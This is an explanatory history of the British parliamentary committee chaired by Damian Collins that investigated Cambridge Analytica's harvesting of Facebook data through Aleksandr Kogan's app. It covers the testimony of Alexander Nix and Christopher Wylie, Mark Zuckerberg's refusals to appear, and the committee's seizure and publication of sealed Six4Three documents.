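# Damian Collins's confrontation with Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg and Cambridge Analytica, 2018–2019

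## The inquiry Damian Collins led and the Facebook data it pursued

In 2018 and 2019 a committee of British MPs investigated how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained information about tens of millions of Facebook users, and how much Facebook had known about it. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, chaired the committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, refused three times to appear before it. The committee later obtained internal Facebook documents that a court in California had sealed, and published a selection of them.

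### Collins and his committee

Collins had been the MP for Folkestone and Hythe, in Kent, since 2010, and had previously worked at the advertising agency M&C Saatchi. He campaigned for Remain in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, and his inquiry later examined the Leave campaigns as well. In October 2016 MPs elected him chair of what soon became the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, and he held the post until late 2019.

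A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a subject, takes evidence and reports to the House of Commons. It cannot fine a company or convict anyone. Collins's committee monitored the government department responsible for media and digital policy. In July 2018 it had eleven members: five Conservatives including Collins, five from Labour and one from the Scottish National Party.

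The committee can, however, order witnesses and documents ("persons, papers and records") to be brought before it. Most witnesses accept an invitation, so committees seldom need to issue a formal order. Contempt of Parliament is an act or omission that obstructs Parliament's work, such as defying a committee's order. Parliamentary privilege legally prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, and it also covers evidence that a committee publishes.

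The inquiry initially focused on fake news rather than Facebook's data. The committee launched it in January 2017 but had to start again after that June's general election. UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, the official list of the inquiry's publications, dates the reopening to 15 September 2017. The terms of reference covered where biased commentary becomes lies, how "fake news" affects trust in journalism, and whether online advertising makes it profitable. That autumn Collins wrote to Zuckerberg and to Twitter about Russian-linked accounts.

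The inquiry changed direction in early 2018. Members had read a 2015 *Guardian* article about Cambridge Analytica, and in February they asked Facebook's representatives about app developers and data harvesting. A month later the story broke worldwide. *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2018), the interim report of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, explains that the hearings that followed concentrated on it. By then the members had held a session in Washington, the first public, live-broadcast hearing any select committee had held abroad.

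According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's final report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), the committee held 23 oral evidence sessions, heard 73 witnesses, asked more than 4,350 questions and received over 170 written submissions. Twenty of those sessions and 61 of those witnesses came before the interim report of July 2018. The members therefore heard most of their witnesses before seeing any of the sealed Facebook documents, and could not question those witnesses about them.

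### How the data moved from Facebook to SCL

An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another. Facebook's API let outside apps request data about its users. In the first version, this included friends' data, meaning information about an app user's Facebook friends who had not installed the app. Zuckerberg (2018), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, told US senators that the original reasoning was that a calendar should be able to show your friends' birthdays, and an address book their pictures.

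Friends could block this in their privacy settings, but the default was to allow it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, examined the arrangement at length. Facebook had policies for developers, but the ICO concluded in *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) that the company had not done enough to stop apps from collecting data unlawfully.

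In April 2014 Facebook announced a second version of the API that would end apps' access to data about users' friends. New apps lost access at once, but existing apps kept it for another year, which made them valuable. Cambridge Analytica wanted friends' data for its work on American election campaigns but had no old app. Witnesses told the ICO that the company first approached David Stillwell, a Cambridge University academic whose quiz app had already built up a large Facebook dataset. He refused, citing data protection. In May 2014 another Cambridge academic, Aleksandr Kogan, offered to do the work with his own app.

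Kogan set up a company for the purpose, Global Science Research (GSR). On 4 June 2014 it signed a contract with SCL Elections, which belonged to the same group as Cambridge Analytica. The contract, which the committee quoted, described GSR's method as relying on "a pre-existing application functioning under Facebook's old terms of service".

Only weeks earlier, on 6 May, Kogan had asked Facebook to let this same app keep its extended access beyond May 2015, for research. Facebook refused, as the ICO (2020) recounted in its closing letter to the committee, but left the app's existing access in place for the grace period, and the app kept collecting data.

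The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, set out the route in detail in a 2019 complaint, *In the Matter of Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix*. The steps below follow that complaint. Its claims were allegations when the FTC made them, though the ICO gave much the same account, based on material it had seized.

1. Over the summer of 2014 Qualtrics, a survey company, recruited Americans to answer a personality questionnaire for a few dollars each.
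2. During the survey the app asked permission to take some of the person's Facebook data. Half the participants at first refused. The organisers then added a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". In fact it took each user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads straight to a profile.
3. Through the API the app collected the user's gender, birth date, city, list of friends and "likes" of public pages. For each friend it collected a name, Facebook ID, gender, birth date, city and likes.
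4. GSR compared the participants' answers with their likes, and so trained an algorithm to predict personality from likes alone. It could then score the friends, who had answered no questions, generally if they had liked at least ten pages.
5. GSR matched the people it had scored to US voter records that SCL supplied, and sent the matched records back with the scores attached.

The first contract covered eleven states. A second, in January 2015, added the other 39, and that spring GSR also handed over the Facebook data it had used to train the algorithm. The last transfer was in May 2015, the month the grace period ended. The public came to know the app by its later name, "thisisyourdigitallife".

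A few hundred thousand installations could reach tens of millions of people because the app also collected the profiles of each installer's Facebook friends, unless those friends had changed a default setting. Suppose the first installer has 300 friends, all of whom kept the default. The app now has 301 profiles. If a second installer also has 300 such friends but shares 50 of them with the first, the app adds her profile and 250 new ones, for a total of 552. Overlap slows the growth, but each installation still adds hundreds of people.

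The real totals fit this pattern. About 300,000 people used the app, and Facebook estimated that it had collected data on up to 87 million. That is up to 290 profiles per installation, including 289 from people who had not been asked. The ratio was even higher in the UK, where Facebook counted 1,040 users of the app (1,765 on another of its counts) and at least a million people whose data the app reached. Presumably many of them were friends of users in other countries.

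Facebook's figure of 87 million users was an upper estimate. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* quoted a post in which the company admitted that it did not know precisely what data the app had shared or how many people this affected. Estimates of the number of app users also vary, from Facebook's first figure of 270,000 to the ICO's upper figure of 320,000 in 2018.

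SCL received less data than the app collected. In 2020 the ICO estimated that SCL had received data on about 30 million registered US voters, some of it modelled scores. Kogan told the committee that SCL had spent between $600,000 and $800,000 paying the participants. On those figures, SCL spent two or three cents per voter.

### The disclosures of 2015 and 2018

On 11 December 2015, more than two years before the story became a scandal, Harry Davies of the *Guardian* broke it in a report on the Republican senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015), published in *Fortune* the same day, summarised his report that a little-known data company inside the campaign was supplying psychological profiles based on what millions of people had put on Facebook.

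Facebook responded privately. It removed Kogan's app and demanded that he, Cambridge Analytica and others who had received the data certify that they had destroyed it. Grewal (2018), the company's deputy general counsel, gave this account in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* and wrote that all of them did certify, but he did not say how long it took. Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, signed SCL's certificate in April 2017, about sixteen months after the *Guardian* article. The ICO found that SCL staff had searched their servers for the data in early 2016, were still deleting copies when Nix signed, and were unsure whether the deletion had worked.

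On 16 March 2018 Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica, SCL, Kogan and Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. The next day the *Observer* and the *New York Times* published Wylie's account and put the number of affected profiles at 50 million. Facebook raised this to 87 million on 4 April. Segarra (2018) noted in *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* that Facebook would also notify the people concerned.

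Facebook objected to the word "breach". In an update on 17 March, Grewal called the claim of a data breach "completely false", because users had chosen to sign up, "everyone involved gave their consent", and no one had stolen a password or broken into a system. He was right that there was no break-in, since the API worked as Facebook had designed it. His point about consent is much weaker. The friends of people who installed the app made up more than 99 per cent of those affected in Facebook's own estimate, and they had agreed to nothing beyond leaving a default setting unchanged. Even the people who installed the app had agreed because of a false promise. LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) summarises the FTC's unanimous ruling in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived them. Collins's committee eventually focused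 on Facebook's design, the obvious thing to question if nobody had hacked the system.

Collins raised the matter in the Commons on Monday 19 March with an urgent question, which obliges a minister to come and answer the same day. According to the parliamentary transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2018), he said that surveys of 270,000 users had opened up 50 million profiles. He also said that Facebook had known for more than two years and had not acted against Cambridge Analytica, suspending it only when the *Observer* was about to publish.

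"Nothing" was too strong, since Facebook had demanded that the data be deleted and eventually got a certificate of deletion. But it had also let the firm keep using the platform. Collins was nearly right about the timing. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg told senators that Facebook had learned from news organisations that the data might still exist.

Collins also wanted someone in Britain to have the legal authority "to go behind the curtain" and inspect how technology companies used data. Matt Hancock, the Secretary of State, replied that the Information Commissioner was already investigating and had asked for the power to compel testimony. He reminded the committee that it had "the power of summons" itself. When another MP said that Cambridge Analytica and Facebook should be called back to explain their earlier evidence, Collins answered, "They will be." He wrote to Zuckerberg the next day.

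The main events from February 2018 to February 2019 were these:

- **February 2018:** Facebook's representatives and Alexander Nix give evidence to the committee, in separate hearings.
- **16–17 March:** Facebook suspends Cambridge Analytica; the *Observer* and the *New York Times* publish Wylie's account.
- **19–20 March:** Collins asks his urgent question, then writes to Zuckerberg.
- **27 March:** Wylie gives evidence to the committee.
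- **10 April:** Zuckerberg testifies to the US Senate.
- **24 April:** Kogan gives evidence to the committee.
- **2 May:** Cambridge Analytica and SCL begin insolvency proceedings.
- **June:** Nix appears before the committee a second time.
- **29 July:** The committee publishes its interim report.
- **19 November:** The committee orders Ted Kramer, whose company Six4Three is suing Facebook in California, to hand over internal Facebook documents.
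- **27 November:** Parliamentarians from nine countries hold a joint hearing in London, without Zuckerberg.
- **5 December:** The committee publishes a first selection of the Six4Three documents.
- **18 February 2019:** The committee publishes its final report and further documents.

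## What Alexander Nix and Christopher Wylie told the committee

In February 2018, before the story broke, the committee heard two denials that Cambridge Analytica held Facebook data. Simon Milner, Facebook's policy director for the UK, gave the first in Washington on 8 February. Christian Matheson, a Labour member, asked him whether the firm held a large amount of Facebook user data, and Milner said no. He said the firm might have data about people on Facebook that it had gathered itself, but not data that Facebook had provided.

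This was defensible if read very literally, because Facebook had released the data to Kogan's app and not to Cambridge Analytica. But Facebook had known since December 2015 where Kogan sent it, and Milner did not tell the committee this. Collins later complained that Facebook had not been "open and honest" that day (Q3323).

### Nix's denials in February

Nix gave the second denial on 27 February, telling the Conservative member Rebecca Pow, "We do not have Facebook data" (Q682). He added that Facebook had no mechanism for giving outsiders its customers' data, even with the customers' consent (Q701–702). His company's contract with GSR showed that this was wrong. Question numbers run consecutively through the inquiry and refer to the transcripts in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018).

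Collins began with a letter in which Nix had denied gathering data from users on Facebook. Nix now agreed that the firm gathered data from them through surveys, and said he had meant only that it took no data belonging to Facebook (Q717–720). Collins then asked whether any of the firm's data came from GSR. Nix answered that GSR had done some research in 2014, which "proved to be fruitless and so the answer is no" (Q730). He also said no when Collins asked whether GSR had supplied data or information, and again when Collins asked whether the firm's datasets drew on anything from GSR "at all" (Q731–732). Collins had no contract to show him, and the questioning moved on.

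The members spent far longer on Leave.EU, the referendum campaign led by the businessman Arron Banks. Nix insisted that his firm had done no "paid or unpaid work for them" (Q648). Collins read him a 2016 article from *Campaign* magazine, published under Nix's name, with the boast that the firm had "already helped supercharge" Leave.EU's social media. Nix blamed an overzealous PR consultant who had written it in anticipation of a contract. Collins pointed out that the article was still on the magazine's website two years later (Q623). Brittany Kaiser, a Cambridge Analytica employee, had also spoken at Leave.EU's launch, and Banks had written in a book that he had hired the firm. When the Labour member Ian Lucas quoted an interview in which Nix spoke of "some work with Leave.EU", Nix replied that by "work" he had meant meetings (Q649).

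Nix made two other claims that mattered later. He said his firm had "no relationship" with AggregateIQ, a Canadian software and advertising company, beyond one software project that lasted about six months in 2014 (Q812). He also said the firm had not used psychological profiling for Donald Trump in 2016, because five and a half months was too short to build it (Q725). Collins found this strange, since profiling was one of the three parts of the method Nix advertised (Q727–728).

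### What Wylie knew and what he inferred

Wylie appeared on 27 March with Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a data protection campaigner who had spent over a year trying to get his records from Facebook. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's transcript, Wylie joined SCL in June 2013 as research director. He told Nix in July 2014 that he wanted to leave, and scaled down his work until that autumn's American elections. His evidence is much better on the period when Kogan collected much of the data, while Wylie was still at the firm, than on the referendum and the Trump campaign, which took place after he left.

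| Wylie's claim | His basis for it |
|---|---|
| Kogan's app harvested Facebook data for SCL (Q1305, Q1317) | He worked on the project and gave the committee signed contracts, invoices and emails |
| The data was the firm's "foundational dataset" (Q1305, Q1318) | He saw the early modelling himself, but not the firm's later work |
| AggregateIQ had access to the data (Q1304, Q1314) | He had its software contract, and inferred access from how targeting software works |
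| Vote Leave and a smaller group, BeLeave, secretly co-ordinated (Q1307, Q1375) | He gave the Electoral Commission three binders of emails, invoices and logs |
| AggregateIQ called the arrangement "totally illegal" (Q1307) | He recalled a conversation with Jeff Silvester of AggregateIQ |
| Cambridge Analytica had a relationship with Leave.EU (Q1355) | He had left; he relied on documents and recordings from other people |
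| Cheating could have changed the referendum result (Q1312) | He inferred it |

Wylie said the harvesting began with a pilot on 10,000 people in late May 2014, followed within days by the large contract. He said SCL paid the survey companies directly. GSR's own fee was £3.14, "pi pounds", because a valid contract needs some payment, and Kogan could keep the data for research (Q1323). According to Wylie, the firm had not used Kogan's Cambridge colleagues because Michal Kosinski, who worked with David Stillwell, had asked for $500,000 and half the royalties (Q1322). The ICO heard that Stillwell himself had refused, which does not necessarily contradict Wylie's account.

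Wylie described using the data to train algorithms to find people with a particular mix of traits. For example, someone both very open to new ideas and very anxious might be prone to conspiracy theories. A campaign could surround such people with stories they would never see on the BBC, until they began to wonder why the mainstream media was silent (Q1320). Collins asked whether returning the raw data would undo any of this. Wylie compared the models to a translated book, in which the words change but the information survives (Q1344). If he was right, Facebook's 2015 demand that the data be destroyed could not have worked unless it also covered the models.

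Wylie called Nix's evidence "exceptionally misleading" and said he thought it was dishonest (Q1306). He had documents to support this. Nix had signed the contract, which described an app that would collect friends' data.

The AggregateIQ evidence is harder to assess. Wylie had recruited the company's founders for SCL in 2013. They did not want to move to London, so they set up a Canadian company, which appeared on SCL's internal staff list as "SCL Canada" (Q1298–1299). AggregateIQ had just declared that it had never been part of Cambridge Analytica or SCL. Wylie conceded that this was "technically true" but said that the company worked almost entirely for them (Q1302). About 40 per cent of the spending of Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, went to AggregateIQ. Wylie asked where the company could have found enough British data in two months, and admitted that part of his answer was speculation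 (Q1300).

Wylie had very little evidence that AggregateIQ's work had changed the referendum result. He first argued that the effect did not matter, since an Olympic athlete caught doping loses the medal whether or not the drug helped (Q1311). When the Conservative member Simon Hart pressed him, he said it was "completely reasonable to say that there could have been a different outcome" (Q1312). He said he had seen AggregateIQ's adverts in American projects persuade 5 to 7 per cent of people to donate, sign up or attend something, compared with the usual 1 or 2 per cent, but he had not seen its Brexit work closely (Q1315).

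Those percentages do not measure changed votes. People who sign up to a campaign often support it already, and Wylie warned that a conversion was not the same as turnout (Q1352). AggregateIQ had told him that it concentrated on 5 to 7 million people, and the Labour member Jo Stevens put the decisive margin at 600,000 voters. To move that many from Remain to Leave, the adverts would have had to persuade roughly 9 to 12 per cent of the target group. Wylie's accusation of cheating concerned only the spending above the legal limit, which paid for a small part of the campaign.

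Collins was gentler with Wylie than he had been with Nix, and even supplied the phrase "mafia-style franchise" for the network of companies (Q1313). But he stopped Wylie speculating about what Vote Leave's managers had known (Q1310), and he asked whether documents supported the gravest allegation, that AggregateIQ had distributed hacked material and violent videos in Nigeria (Q1301). Wylie pointed to one of the videos and to newspaper reporting. The video's existence does not prove that AggregateIQ distributed it, and the company told the committee that it had refused to do so.

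Julian Knight, a Conservative, asked the toughest questions. Wylie had kept a copy of the Kogan data after leaving, and in January 2016 he had pitched a data project to Vote Leave, which turned him down. Knight asked whether he was "possibly a failed Alexander Nix" (Q1421). Wylie replied that he had deleted the data in 2015, that it covered mostly Americans, and that he had not spent a year and a half on a vendetta over a small pilot. The pitch is a fair reason to be careful with his opinions about Vote Leave, but it has no bearing on the GSR contract.

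### Nix's return in June

When Nix returned to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 6 June, his companies were insolvent and the committee had Wylie's papers. The transcript opens with an argument over whether he could read out a statement, during which Collins told him, "It is not your place to insist on anything" (Q3196).

Nix corrected the GSR answer. He said he had understood Collins to be asking what the firm still held, and that on whether GSR had ever supplied data, "of course the answer to this question should have been 'Yes'" (Q3288). Collins read the February exchange back to him and said it contained no ambiguity (Q3290). Nix's explanation just about fits the first question, which was in the present tense, but not the second, which asked whether GSR had supplied anything. After the committee raised the inconsistency, he had let ten weeks pass without writing to correct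 it, although he had told the BBC's *Newsnight* about the data in March.

Nix stood by the word "fruitless". He said that GSR had delivered modelled scores, but that building another model on top of them worked less well than Facebook's own advertising tools. The firm had therefore abandoned the scores and relied on commercial data from companies such as Acxiom and Experian (Q3325–3329). Collins replied that the contract set out what everyone had believed at the time, and that a second contract had followed. This is a strong point because, although disappointment with the results could have come later, SCL would hardly have ordered more of the scores if it already thought them worthless. When Pow asked whether he still maintained that the firm did not work with Facebook data, Nix declined to answer because of the ICO's investigation (Q3316), although Collins had already told him that the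 ICO did not object (Q3296).

Nix said he felt "entirely vindicated" over Leave.EU, after the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign spending, found in May that the relationship never went beyond initial scoping work (Q3345). But he also confirmed that his firm had analysed the membership database of UKIP, the anti-EU party, and billed it £41,500, though in February he had described only meetings. He said UKIP never paid and the firm never handed over the results (Q3333–3340).

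Nix also expanded his account of AggregateIQ's work, from one six-month project to several projects, including digital marketing. Collins listed jobs in Trinidad, on the 2014 American elections and for Ted Cruz, and quoted Silvester's estimate that SCL had provided about 80 per cent of AggregateIQ's revenue for two years (Q3277). During the hearing, a security researcher, Chris Vickery, messaged the committee that files he had found contained the passwords to SCL's data. Nix, who had said that AggregateIQ could not see raw data, now said that he could not be certain (Q3306).

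Nix made two arguments against Wylie that were in tension. He credited Wylie with introducing both Kogan and AggregateIQ, and called him the "architect" of the data project (Q3275). He also called him a jealous rival who had taken a much larger dataset and pitched it to the same Republicans (Q3324). Collins stopped him, saying that the committee was relying on contracts Nix had signed and not merely on Wylie's opinion (Q3320–3321). Nix identified a real weakness in the Brexit evidence, but he misquoted it. Wylie had named Kaiser and AggregateIQ, then said that "these people and these companies" all played a pivotal role (Q1381). Nix told the committee that Wylie had said this of Cambridge Analytica (Q3348).

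Collins also asked about an undercover Channel 4 film, broadcast in March, in which Nix discussed using Ukrainian women to entrap politicians and said this "works very well". Nix now said this was "just a lie to impress" the supposed client (Q3227). Collins presented a 2014 pitch to clients in Mongolia that offered "stings" and "infiltrations" (Q3232). Nix said he did not know the document and that the firm had never done such work.

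In September 2020 the Insolvency Service, which investigates the directors of failed companies, announced that Nix had accepted a seven-year ban from running a company. He did not dispute that he had caused or permitted SCL Elections or its associates to market potentially unethical services, including bribery stings and honey traps. This supports Collins's suspicion that the film did not show an isolated lapse. But the ban concerned the services the companies offered. It did not establish that they had carried any of them out, and it did not concern the Facebook data.

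### Whether the data was taken, used and effective

By June 2018 nobody disputed that SCL had obtained the data. Nix said it covered 26 or 27 million Americans (Q3317), close to the ICO's later estimate.

The evidence that anyone used the data varies by campaign. The contracts and Nix's own account of trying out the models show that SCL at least used it in the American elections of 2014. Nix denied that it was used in Trump's campaign, and Wylie was in no position to contradict him. Kogan's data was not used in the referendum. Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn’t Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says* reported the conclusion of Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, that no one could have used it there. The people in SCL's dataset were American voters. In her letter of October 2020, Denham also found that the firm had played no part in the referendum beyond some initial inquiries,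 which broadly supports Nix.

Some coverage treated the letter as an acquittal. The headline of City A.M.'s *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* is accurate about Brexit, but the article also says Denham found "no evidence of illegal activity". The law firm Wiggin noted that she would have considered action over Cambridge Analytica's poor data practices if the company had still been trading. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that informed critics had never accused Cambridge Analytica of working for the Leave campaigns. That goes too far, because Collins's committee had spent much of its first session with Nix on this suspicion, and Wylie had encouraged it.

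Wylie's claims about Vote Leave were better supported. In July 2018 the Electoral Commission found that Vote Leave had worked jointly with BeLeave, whose money went to AggregateIQ, and had exceeded its £7 million spending limit by almost £500,000. The Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000. That November, the ICO reported that AggregateIQ had worked closely with SCL as a contractor but was a separate legal entity.

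No regulator found that any of this changed votes, and what the ICO learned about SCL's models makes a large effect less likely. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) quotes Denham's description of the firm's methods as "in the main, well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The ICO also concluded that the models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. SCL staff had doubted the models and worried about the gap between the firm's advertising and its work. These findings lend some support to Nix's word "fruitless" and cast doubt on what he had been telling clients for years.

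But Denham was investigating how companies handled data, and did not measure how voters responded to adverts. Dehaye had told the committee in March that it might be looking for the wrong effect. He said everyone was asking whether a psychological profile could change one person's vote, when it was probably easier to start a rumour and let people pass it on (Q1461). Only Facebook had the records needed to check whether this had happened.

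## Zuckerberg's refusals, the seizure of the documents and the limits of Parliament's powers

On 20 March 2018, Collins first asked Zuckerberg to explain what Facebook had known. In his letter, which AFP (2018) quotes, he wrote that the company's officials had been "misleading to the committee" and that it was time to hear from an executive senior enough to account for a "catastrophic failure of process". Zuckerberg had promised at New Year to fix Facebook, and Collins hoped that he would come in person and gave him six days to reply.

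### Eight months of letters

Rebecca Stimson, Facebook's head of public policy in the UK, answered on 26 March. Verdict reported that she offered Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, or Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Collins was happy to hear from Cox but did not withdraw his request for Zuckerberg, according to AOL's *Facebook chief's bid to dodge MPs' questions branded 'absolutely astonishing'* (2018). Facebook eventually sent Schroepfer.

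The members questioned Schroepfer for five hours on 26 April. PoliticsHome's *Mark Zuckerberg threatened with summons over refusal to face MPs* describes him dodging dozens of questions and promising written answers. Collins complained that Facebook had presented Schroepfer as someone who could speak for Zuckerberg. On 1 May he threatened a formal summons in a letter quoted in The Register's *UK Parliament roars* (2018). He conceded that Parliament had no jurisdiction over Zuckerberg in California, but said it would have jurisdiction "the next time he enters the country".

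Stimson replied on 14 May to the 39 questions that the committee had sent after Schroepfer's hearing. She added that Zuckerberg had "no plans to meet with the committee or travel to the U.K.", as CBS News' *Facebook tells Parliament Zuckerberg "has no plans" to appear* reported. Eight days later, Zuckerberg took questions at the European Parliament in Brussels. Collins had sent questions ahead and, according to the Associated Press, asked members there to put them to Zuckerberg on his behalf.

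On 31 October, Collins and Bob Zimmer, who chaired the equivalent Canadian committee, wrote a joint letter proposing a single hearing for several parliaments in London on 27 November. In *'International grand committee' hearing*, Collins and Zimmer (2018) accepted that Zuckerberg could not make himself available to every parliament. Facebook declined on 2 November. According to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg rebuffs request to appear before UK parliament* (2018), its reason was that he could not appear before all parliaments, the problem the joint hearing was meant to solve.

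Australia, Argentina and Ireland then joined the request, and on 12 November Facebook declined again, writing that Zuckerberg was "not able to be in London". Collins called the letter a "corporate puff piece". He also said, in the DCMS Committee's *Mark Zuckerberg 'not able' to attend unprecedented international joint hearing in London* (2018), that the refusals made Zuckerberg look as if he had "something to hide". The refusals are poor evidence of that, because regulators in Britain and America were investigating Facebook, and a chief executive with nothing to hide might still have avoided another public hearing.

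The last letter, *'International grand committee' hearing*, was dated 16 November, by which time Brazil, Singapore and Latvia had also joined. In it, Collins, Zimmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that Facebook had ruled out only a trip to London, and they offered a video link. They asked for an answer by 19 November, but the official list of the inquiry's publications contains no reply.

The committee later wrote that Zuckerberg had refused three times. Facebook's letters contain four refusals, if Stimson's "no plans" in May counts as one.

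The hearing went ahead on 27 November without Zuckerberg. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, 24 representatives from nine countries heard seven hours of evidence. Belgium and France took part, but Australia, which had signed the letters, did not. Facebook sent Richard Allan, its vice president for policy solutions and a Liberal Democrat peer. City A.M.'s *MPs and international ministers blast Facebook's Zuckerberg over non-appearance* (2018) describes an empty chair marking Zuckerberg's absence. The representatives also signed a set of principles for regulating technology platforms.

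### Why Zuckerberg was never formally in contempt

The committee never issued Zuckerberg a summons, although some newspapers wrote that he had defied one. In a Commons debate on 2 April 2019 (Parallel Parliament, *Damian Collins*), a fellow MP asked why the committee was pursuing another absent witness and not Zuckerberg. Collins answered that an invitation "is all that we could do". Zuckerberg was neither a British national nor a resident, and a committee can summon a foreigner only while they are in the country.

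MPs had faced a similar refusal in 2011, when Irene Rosenfeld, the chief executive of Kraft Foods, would not discuss her company's takeover of Cadbury with them. Andrew Kennon, who was the Commons' Clerk of Committees (its senior official for select committees) from 2011 to 2016, recalled the case in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* (2018). Rosenfeld was in America, where no committee could serve an order on her, and she presumably stayed out of Britain. Rupert Murdoch did obey a summons that year, probably because he had large businesses in Britain to protect.

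Zuckerberg therefore had no order to disobey. The House decides what counts as contempt, so in theory it could still have held him in contempt for refusing. But the committee never reported him to the House, although it did report Kramer and Dominic Cummings, the former campaign director of Vote Leave.

### How the committee obtained the documents

Unlike Zuckerberg, Ted Kramer came to London. His company, Six4Three, had made an app for finding photographs of people in swimwear and was suing Facebook in California over access to the API. Through the lawsuit, Six4Three had obtained internal Facebook papers under a protective order that barred it from disclosing them.

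Kramer's lawyers gave his account of what followed, the fullest available, in Six4Three's *Plaintiff's Brief in Response to November 20, 2018 Order* (2018). By then he had broken a court order, so he had good reason to stress the pressure on him. He said Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist behind the *Observer*'s Cambridge Analytica story, met him in May and August and offered to raise his case with Collins. On 1 October he emailed Collins a summary of the public court filings. On 3 November Collins asked for the confidential papers, and Kramer refused. He refused again on 12 November, after the committee's clerk wrote to him.

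Kramer landed in London on Monday 19 November and found an order from the committee in his email. It gave him until 5pm the next day to produce the unredacted version of Six4Three's court filing opposing Facebook's attempt to have the case dismissed, along with any related documents or notes.

Kramer's lawyers told the committee that he could not comply, and alerted Facebook. Facebook's lawyers replied that he should not have had access to its most confidential papers. Kramer's lawyers found that he had access through a shared Dropbox folder and began moving the files, not realising that Dropbox had already saved copies to his laptop.

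On 20 November Judge V. Raymond Swope, in San Mateo County, issued an order blocking the handover of the sealed documents and asked what authority the committee had to overrule his court. The committee gave Kramer a new deadline of 11am on 21 November. At about nine that morning the Serjeant at Arms, the official who carries out the House's orders, followed Kramer into his hotel lobby and served him with the papers. At 11am the committee met and formally instructed Collins to report Kramer to the House. It published the report that afternoon.

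The *Independent*, following the *Observer*, reported that someone escorted Kramer to Parliament and warned him that he risked fines and imprisonment. Kramer said he went alone, without consulting his lawyers, to persuade Collins that he could not hand over the papers. His version is more believable on this point, because being escorted would have given him a better excuse in court.

Once there, he said, he spent two hours in Collins's office without a lawyer. Collins and his staff told him that he was in contempt and could be fined and possibly imprisoned. He did not know whether he was free to leave, and he panicked. He searched the Dropbox folder by keyword and copied files with promising names to a USB drive without opening them. He gave the drive to Collins and went straight to the airport.

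Kennon thought it "inconceivable" that any parliamentary official had authority to threaten Kramer with a fine or prison, or could have compelled him to come to the House. But Kennon had left his post two years earlier and was reasoning from procedure. He also addressed only officials, while Kramer's account includes Collins himself. Two days after the meeting, the committee wrote to Kramer's lawyers to explain its powers, mentioning that past punishments for contempt had included imprisonment and fines, though the House now used such powers "sparingly". Someone in Collins's office may well have given Kramer a similar explanation, and a foreigner without a lawyer would have heard it as a threat.

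Collins described the episode differently in November 2021 to the Committee of Privileges, the Commons committee that deals with contempt. He cited Kramer as an example while discussing witnesses who want to help but are in a sensitive position, such as whistleblowers (Q216). Kramer had written to Collins first. But he had also refused twice in writing, and his lawyers had sent Collins's committee three letters saying that he could not comply, so he does not appear from the record to have been eager to hand over sealed papers.

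The court filings also raised the question of who had told Collins that Kramer was in London. Kramer said he had given the name of his hotel only to Cadwalladr, in a calendar invitation two days before he arrived. Techdirt's *Exec Who Had Sealed US Court Docs Seized By UK Parliament* inferred that she had tipped off Collins, and objected that a reporter should not use the state to force documents out of a source. Cadwalladr and the *Guardian* declined to comment. The inference is reasonable, since she had alerted Collins to the case and was the first to report the seizure, but it is circumstantial and relies on Kramer's word that nobody else knew.

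### Whether a court could have stopped publication

When Six4Three's lawyers learned what Kramer had done, they asked Collins to return the papers unread. He replied that he had "already viewed" them. According to CNN's *Internal documents Facebook has fought to keep private obtained by UK Parliament*, Allan wrote on 25 November, acknowledging that parliamentary privilege protected what people said at a hearing but suggesting that Collins wait for guidance from the Californian judge. Collins answered that the House could order documents within the UK and that a committee could publish them. The committee published a selection of some 250 pages on 5 December. Zuckerberg, who had declined to answer the committee for eight months, responded on his Facebook page within four hours.

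No British court would have stopped the publication, because parliamentary privilege protected it. According to Kennon, Facebook could have had an argument only if the committee had skipped formalities such as agreeing to publish at a formal meeting and recording the decision in the minutes.

Allan had also warned Collins that the papers were "subjudice", meaning that a court was still considering the case. The Commons has its own rule against discussing such cases, but it applies to British courts, and Six4Three had sued Facebook in California. Kennon wrote that if the company had sued in England, the rule would have prevented the committee from even seeking the papers.

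Tech Monitor (2018) reported the American judge's view that publishing the unredacted documents would be contempt of his court. He could act against Kramer but not against a committee of the House of Commons. Collins acknowledged in 2021 that privilege covered the documents once the committee had published them, but not Kramer's act of handing them over. The American litigation over the handover was still going on at that time.

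The protective order required Facebook to challenge a demand like the committee's where it was issued, in this case Britain. But the committee believed that nobody could appeal against its orders. Facebook went to the judge in California instead.

The committee's power to punish Kramer was much less certain than its power to publish. The House last fined anyone in the 1660s and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. *Written evidence of Professor Tom Hickman QC and Harry Balfour-Lynn* argues that both powers have since ceased to exist in law, at least against people who are not members, and notes that the House had never used them to help a select committee investigate. Hickman and Balfour-Lynn wrote that if Kramer had called Parliament's "bluff" in court, the judges would have had to decide whether the powers still existed. A parliamentary committee had concluded in 2013 that they did, so a lawyer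 could hardly have told Kramer with confidence what would happen if he kept the papers.

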